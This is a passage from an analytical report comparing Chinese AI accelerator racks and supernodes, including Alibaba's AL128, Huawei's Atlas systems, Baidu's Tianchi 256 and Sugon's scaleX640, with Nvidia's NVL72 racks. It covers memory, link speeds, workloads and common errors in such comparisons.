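A 400 Gb/s card can carry 50 GB/s, while each die of a 910C has nearly 200 GB/s on the fast network. This link, about four times as fast, made the exchange only 1.6 times as fast with the standard library and 2.1 times as fast with the better one. Some of the InfiniBand system's traffic must have stayed inside its servers, since 61 GB/s is more than the card can carry. The M890's fast network will probably also speed up exchanges by less than its stated bandwidth suggests, and how much less will depend on T-Head's communication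 library.

In complete workloads, StrataCL raised the throughput of DeepSeek V4 Flash by a factor of 1.9 on 96 chips and shortened training steps for DeepSeek V3.2 by a factor of 1.4 on 256 chips. The baseline was Huawei's production library, so customers had presumably been getting the lower speeds. The authors plan to release the code when the paper is formally published.

Customers can run into more basic problems than slow transfers. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes deploying two large models on 16 Ascend 910 devices in one server. One model graded the answers of other language models, and the second answered questions about images. Getting both to work took twelve source code changes to the Ascend version of vLLM. Yu also had to turn off several speed optimizations because they caused crashes or wrong results.

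Under sustained load, the chips sometimes failed with memory errors that Yu could not trace, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Total output peaked at about four parallel streams of requests and fell sharply at six. Dozens of requests were queued at six streams, so a stream seems to contain many requests, and the peak at four does not mean that the server could handle only four users.

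Yu eventually served both models correctly. The study covers only one server and one series of software versions, with models that use unusual features. It is not a controlled speed test and does not cover the network between servers. Still, the outside team spent much of its effort on repairs to run less common models. That contrasts sharply with Huawei's own tests, in which engineers ran thousands of conversations on a model they had tuned for months or longer.

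There is no similar field study of the M890. T-Head's software is newer to outside customers than Huawei's, so the lack of published complaints is no reason to expect that moving to the M890 will be easier. A company with an unusual model should plan for this kind of work on either system.

### What exists of the Atlas 950

On paper, Huawei's next system is far larger than anything Alibaba has announced. In September 2025, Eric Xu presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which would hold up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips and fill 128 computing cabinets and 32 switch cabinets on 1,000 square metres. It would have a delay of 2.1 microseconds and go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026. Each computing cabinet holds 64 chips, as Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* also reports, so Huawei has caught up with the AL128's density per rack width, at least before counting the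 switch cabinets.

The 950 chips come in two versions with the same processor die but different memory:

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Prefill and recommendation systems | Decode and training |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1 petaflops | 1 petaflops |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Planned availability | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

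The 950DT has the same amount of memory as the M890, and both chips support 4-bit numbers. The 950DT's link speed of 2 TB/s is probably the total for both directions, as Huawei's figure for the 910C is. That would give it 1 TB/s each way, compared with 800 or 400 GB/s for the M890.

The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 AI chips, an eighth of the announced maximum, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* points out. Huawei Cloud chose the same size for its rental service. According to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), the company planned to open the service in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November.

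TechNode reports that the rented system has 256 TB of memory that every chip can address. That is about 250 GB per AI chip, more than either version of the 950 has, so the total must include the host processors' memory. The AI chips alone would have 131 or 147 TB, depending on the version, which is a better figure to compare with the 9.2 TB of an M890 instance.

In September, Huawei said the Ascend 950 SuperPoD was in large-scale commercial use (Global Times, *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*, 2026). Huawei did not say how many systems were in use or how large they were, and it is unclear which chip they use. The company had scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so some of these systems may contain the 950PR. That chip's memory is half as fast as the 910C's, which would make it a poor choice for decode.

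Eric Xu projected that the full Atlas 950 would run inference at 19.6 million tokens per second, 26.5 times as fast as the Atlas 900. Because it would have 21 times as many chips, the gain per chip would be only about a quarter, even with the new chips using 4-bit arithmetic. Training would be 17 times as fast, which is about a fifth slower per chip. Huawei may have assumed a different model for each system, or the figures may include the time that thousands of chips spend waiting for one another. The measurements by Zuo, Hu and their colleagues cannot settle the question because they are all for the 910C.

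The older system, the Atlas 900, is the one with a track record. Huawei had deployed more than 300 by September 2025 and more than 750 by August 2026, according to Eric Xu and Global Times. Five weeks later, Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000. That would mean adding 250 systems in little over a month, compared with an average of about 40 a month over the previous year, so the August figure was probably out of date. If all 1,000 were full-sized, they would contain 384,000 chips.

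Supply is a problem for Huawei's customers too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Huawei could not make enough chips even for China and had no plan for a full international expansion.

### Which workloads suit which design

Huawei builds large domains partly to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, whatever model they run. Eric Xu expects China to remain behind in chip manufacturing for a long time. The approach works only if the network is good enough for hundreds of chips to work together, which is why Huawei pays for the optics and the second switching level. Alibaba faces the same manufacturing limits, but it designed the AL128 mainly for inference, where it can serve more users by adding independent copies of a model.

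Many models do not need Huawei's larger domain. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which takes up about 300 GB in Yu's 8-bit version, Hu and colleagues used groups of 16 chips for prefill and eight for decode. Each group would fit in an M890 domain. Even for the much larger R1, Zuo and colleagues used prefill groups of 16 chips. For models of this size, a compact rack with one switching level is the simpler choice, as long as the chips are fast enough and the software works.

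The clearest reason to choose CloudMatrix384 is to run very wide decode groups. R1's 160-chip group would not fit on 64 chips in the same form, though an M890 domain could hold the model with about four experts per chip in each layer. The xDeepServe team used all 384 chips for one deployment, with 240 doing attention and 144 holding the experts. Each side can then grow separately, which is useful because long conversations mostly add work to attention. Neither team published a test of the same chips in groups of 64, so how much the wider groups increase output is unknown.

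The systems differ more clearly in memory. A 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs at least 92 Ascend 910Cs to hold its weights, less than a quarter of Huawei's domain, but on M890s it has to span two domains.

A large domain is also easier to divide. If an operator's model works best on 48 chips, CloudMatrix384 fits exactly eight such groups. Six M890 domains have the same total number of chips but fit only six groups, leaving 16 chips in each domain for smaller jobs. An operator who can adapt the model to 32 or 64 chips would have none left over.

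For training, Huawei's domain can hold more of a model's working data, but Huawei's track record may matter more. With a training method that needs 12 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 would need at least 309 Ascend 910Cs, all in one domain, or 275 M890s spread across five domains. A single domain is only a convenience here, because pipeline parallelism can run between the M890 domains. Teams have already trained leading models on Huawei's system, so a company that has to train a large language model on Chinese chips now would take a smaller risk with Huawei, if it can get the machines.

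## Comparing it with other Chinese racks and with Nvidia's

Besides Huawei's systems, a Chinese buyer could consider supernodes from Baidu, the search company, and Sugon, a maker of supercomputers. China Mobile and the chipmaker Moore Threads have also helped design a 128-chip rack, but so far it is only a specification.

| System | Chips per rack | Chips per fast domain | Protocol | Status | Models |
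|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL128 with M890 | 128, double-width | 64 | ICN | For rent in units of 64 | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max |
| Baidu Tianchi 256 | Not published | 256, if all share the fast network | Baidu's own | On sale since June 2026 | Ernie, DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax |
| Sugon scaleX640 | 640 | 640, if all share the fast network | HSL | scaleX clusters in use | Software support for Llama, DeepSeek, Kimi |
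| China Mobile and Moore Threads design | 128 | 128 | OISA | Specification only | None reported |

### Baidu's Tianchi 256

In November 2025 Baidu announced a system with 256 of its own Kunlun P800 chips, according to a news story on LexisNexis. The system went on sale in June 2026. *陸企搶進「算力超結點」賽道 百度天池新產品6月上市*, a 聯合新聞網 article written shortly before the launch, says only that the system uses Kunlun chips. Baidu now also sells a newer Kunlun chip, the M100, so buyers may want to ask which one the system uses.

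The P800 has 96 GB of memory and a 16-bit speed of 0.345 petaflops, according to 聯合新聞網's *對標輝達H20！百度崑崙芯首度展示全國產AI晶片M100* (2026). The article lists 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit formats but no 4-bit one. At 8 bits, Kimi K3's weights would take at least 35 P800s, compared with 13 M890s at 4 bits. But 256 P800s have 24.6 TB of memory, 2.7 times as much as an M890 domain. If they all share one fast network, they can easily hold a 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, which is too large for 64 M890s.

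By September, Baidu had deployed about a thousand racks of Tianchi systems and was using them to train trillion-parameter models, according to 证券时报's *百度智能云天池超节点实现全栈国产* (2026). The total number of chips is unclear because the deployment probably includes systems of several sizes, which range from 32 to 512 chips. Baidu has also opened the specifications for the design's power, cooling, links and other modules to rival chipmakers.

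### Sugon's scaleX640 and Sugon 8000

The scaleX640 puts 640 AI chips from Sugon's partner Hygon into one cabinet. 中财网's *超节点量产元年开启* (2026) describes an orthogonal layout, like the AL128's, with the electronics immersed in cooling liquid. Hygon's HSL protocol links the chips, and Sugon's scaleFabric network connects separate systems. Sugon's network cards run at 400 Gb/s, the lower of the two speeds in the AL128's scale-out design. None of these reports includes the link speed between chips inside the cabinet.

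Three clusters of about 10,000 scaleX chips each run at a national computing centre in Zhengzhou, according to IT之家's *中科曙光万伟* (2026). ServerNews' *Sugon создала китайский аналог NVIDIA InfiniBand NDR* reports that scaleFabric lets customers move Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi to the system directly, but gives no speeds for those models.

Sugon completed a larger system, the 100,000-chip Sugon 8000, in July 2026. It is a whole cluster that customers access through the national supercomputing network, so its chip count should be compared with Alibaba's cluster limits rather than the AL128's 128 chips. Its best published results are scientific. In November, a team that used it won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a quantum-chemistry calculation related to how nitrogen turns into ammonia. ZOL's *铁钼辅因子量子化学计算应用摘得戈登·贝尔奖* (2026) also describes a global weather simulation at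 a resolution of 1.5 kilometres, which was a finalist for the climate prize.

The weather simulation needs 64-bit numbers. The M890's listed formats only go up to 32 bits, so a weather centre has a clear reason to prefer Sugon. A company that wants to serve a language model has much less information on which to base its choice.

### The 128-chip reference design

The third system comes closest to what the name AL128 suggests. GMT8 Press' *Moore Threads and China Mobile Research Institute jointly release a 128-core high-density* (2026) describes 128 fully connected chips in a standard single-width rack, and 256 in racks placed side by side. The system uses OISA, a protocol from China Mobile's research institute that covers everything from electrical signals to memory operations. It relies on large, dense cable assemblies, whereas the AL128 plugs its boards directly into one another.

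The specification dates from March 2026, and no product based on it seems to be on sale. China Mobile started its first purchase of supernodes that month, for 6,208 chips. That is not a multiple of 128, so the order cannot consist only of full 128-chip racks.

### The density record

Whether 128 chips in one cabinet were ever an industry record, as 陳 reported in May 2026, depends on how wide a cabinet may be:

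| System | First shown | Chips per cabinet | Chips per ordinary rack width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 72 |
| AL128 | September 2025 | 128 | 64 |
| Sugon scaleX640 | November 2025 | 640 | Cabinet width not published |
| China Mobile and Moore Threads design | March 2026 | 128 | 128, on paper |
| H3C S81000 X1 | September 2026 | 80 | 80 |

The AL128 may have held the record for chips per cabinet for about two months in 2025. It had clearly lost that record by its May 2026 launch, because Sugon's scaleX640 had five times as many chips in a cabinet. 聯合新聞網's *千億級整合告吹後* (2026) calls the scaleX640 the first 640-chip supernode of "single-cabinet class", which doesn't specify the cabinet's exact size. But the scaleX640 would be denser than the AL128 unless its cabinet were at least as wide as ten ordinary racks.

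The AL128 never held the record for chips per rack width, because Nvidia's rack was already denser in 2024. Even with all 144 places filled, the AL128 would only match Nvidia's 72 chips per rack width.

Saving floor space is also a poor reason to choose a rack if its chips are slow. A buyer short of space should compare how much output a model produces per square metre on each rack.

### Nvidia's racks as a yardstick

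US export rules prevent most Chinese buyers from getting Nvidia's newest racks, but Nvidia publishes enough figures to compare them with the M890. The GB200 NVL72 is the established model. Its current successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, began shipping from the server maker Supermicro in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026).

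| | M890 in the AL128 | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per rack | 128, double-width | 72 | 72 |
| Chips per fast domain | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Memory per chip | 144 GB | 186 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory per domain | 9.2 TB | 13.4 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory speed per chip | Not published | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip, one direction | 800 or 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
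| 4-bit arithmetic per chip | Not published | 10 petaflops | 50 petaflops for inference, 35 for training |

The GB200 figures come from NVIDIA and from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, and most of the Vera Rubin figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026).

An M890 domain closely resembles the GB200 NVL72 in layout. Both connect their chips over copper with one switching stage, and the M890 domain has 64 chips to the NVL72's 72. A full AL128 is therefore comparable, at least in chip count, to two slightly smaller NVL72s in one double-width cabinet.

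The M890 comes closest to Nvidia's chips in link speed. Its link speed is at best 89% of the GB200's and at worst 44%. Compared with Vera Rubin's, it is at best 44% and at worst 22%.

Memory matters more for the largest models. With 85% of its memory usable, a GB200 NVL72 has about 11.4 TB, enough for 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits. Nvidia's decode rate is also known from its memory speed. If Kimi K3 were arranged on 64 GB200s as on 64 M890s, each chip would read 37 GB of weights at every step. Reading them would take 4.6 milliseconds at the GB200's 8 TB/s and 1.7 milliseconds at Vera Rubin's speed.

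TechRadar states flatly that Alibaba's system is not faster than Nvidia's. That is very likely right, but the article has no benchmark to support it.

### Why 128 against 72 says little

A system's peak arithmetic speed is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each one. The M890's speed is missing, so Baidu's P800 is a better chip for a worked example. At 16-bit precision:

GB200 NVL72: 72 × 2.5 = 180 petaflops

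Tianchi 256 with P800s: 256 × 0.345 = 88.3 petaflops

180 ÷ 88.3 ≈ 2.0

Baidu's system has 3.6 times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip system but is half as fast. Even the 512-chip version that Baidu planned for the second half of 2026 would reach 177 petaflops with the same chip, just short of Nvidia's system.

For the AL128, the calculation can run backwards. To equal the GB200 NVL72, each of its 128 chips would need

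180 ÷ 128 ≈ 1.4 petaflops

at 16 bits. That is four times the P800's speed and nearly twice that of Huawei's 910C. The only figure in circulation for the M890 is the unsourced 0.6 petaflops, which would give the whole rack 77 petaflops, or 43% of Nvidia's. For a single model in one 64-chip domain, the share would be 21%.

Models run below a system's peak speed because chips also wait for memory and for one another. Even so, Nvidia's 72-chip rack is probably faster than Alibaba's 128-chip system.

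### Choices, constraints and counting

Some of the differences are design choices. Alibaba Cloud chose a double-width cabinet, boards that plug together without cables, and room for other makers' chips. Sugon chose immersion cooling and kept 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has moved away from 64-bit arithmetic. The GB300 NVL72, the generation between the two in the table, has a total of 100 teraflops at 64 bits, according to Nvidia, compared with 2,880 for the GB200 version.

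Chinese systems use more chips mostly because each chip is weaker. Nvidia kept 72 chips per domain from the GB200 to Vera Rubin, while each chip's 4-bit inference speed rose fivefold. Chinese makers can't count on such gains, so they connect more chips. Baidu plans a 1,024-chip system for 2027, with eight 128-chip cabinets and optical links, according to 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026). Alibaba also plans about a thousand chips for its next domains, and Huawei already offers 1,024.

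Nvidia's total link speed of 130 TB/s for the GB200 NVL72 counts both directions. If Alibaba's 102.4 TB/s for the AL128 counts only one, the comparable total is 204.8 TB/s, spread over two domains. Nvidia quotes petabytes per second only for a group of 40 racks, at 10 PB/s in total, which is another sign that the "petabyte" in Alibaba's launch text is a unit error.

### Common errors in such comparisons

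Counting dies as chips can double a system's apparent size. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each Rubin GPU has two in one package. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) reports that Nvidia had planned to name its racks by the number of dies, then returned to counting packages. The Vera Rubin NVL72 would be an "NVL144" if counted by dies. Nvidia also has a later rack called Kyber NVL144, so the same number can refer to two different machines. Translation also causes confusion. GMT8 Press' headline gives the China Mobile design 128 "cores", but the text describes 128 cards, each containing many cores.

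It is also a mistake to compare announced systems with ones that customers can already use. Nvidia described the Vera Rubin chips as in full production in March 2026. At the end of May, NVIDIA (2026) said the platform was "ramping into full production", and Supermicro's racks shipped in September. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive insisted the company's plans were intact but did not address rumours that Kyber had been delayed from 2027 to 2028. The M890's successor, the V900, is planned for 2027, so it should be compared with whatever Nvidia ships then. TechRadar lists it with 216 GB of memory and 1,200 GB/s links.

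The largest errors come from comparing peak speeds at different precisions. Nvidia's table lists the GB200 NVL72 at 1,440 petaflops at 4 bits. Dividing that by the Tianchi 256's 88.3 petaflops at 16 bits makes Nvidia's rack look 16 times as fast, when the like-for-like ratio is 2. The difference in precision inflates the ratio by a factor of four. Sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros, inflates it by another factor of two, but it helps only if a model has zeros in the right pattern. At 16 bits the table lists only the sparse speed, so dividing it by the rack's 72 chips gives 5 petaflops per chip, instead of 2.5 without sparsity.

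Comparing racks in a single number format can also be misleading. The GB300 NVL72 is at least as fast as the GB200 NVL72 at 4 bits, but its listed speed for 8-bit integers is a thirtieth of the GB200's. Huawei used 8-bit integers for its DeepSeek tests.

Like the AL128, H3C's S81000 X1 splits the chips in a full rack into more than one domain. It holds up to 80 chips per rack, but each domain has only 40, with 448 GB/s between any two chips, according to IT之家's *新华三发布 UniPoD S81000 X1 超节点，单域支持 40 张国产 GPU*. Those 40 chips have 5,760 GB of memory, or 144 GB each, the same as the M890. A model that has to stay on the fast network can therefore use only 40 of the S81000 X1's 80 chips, compared with 64 of the AL128's 128.
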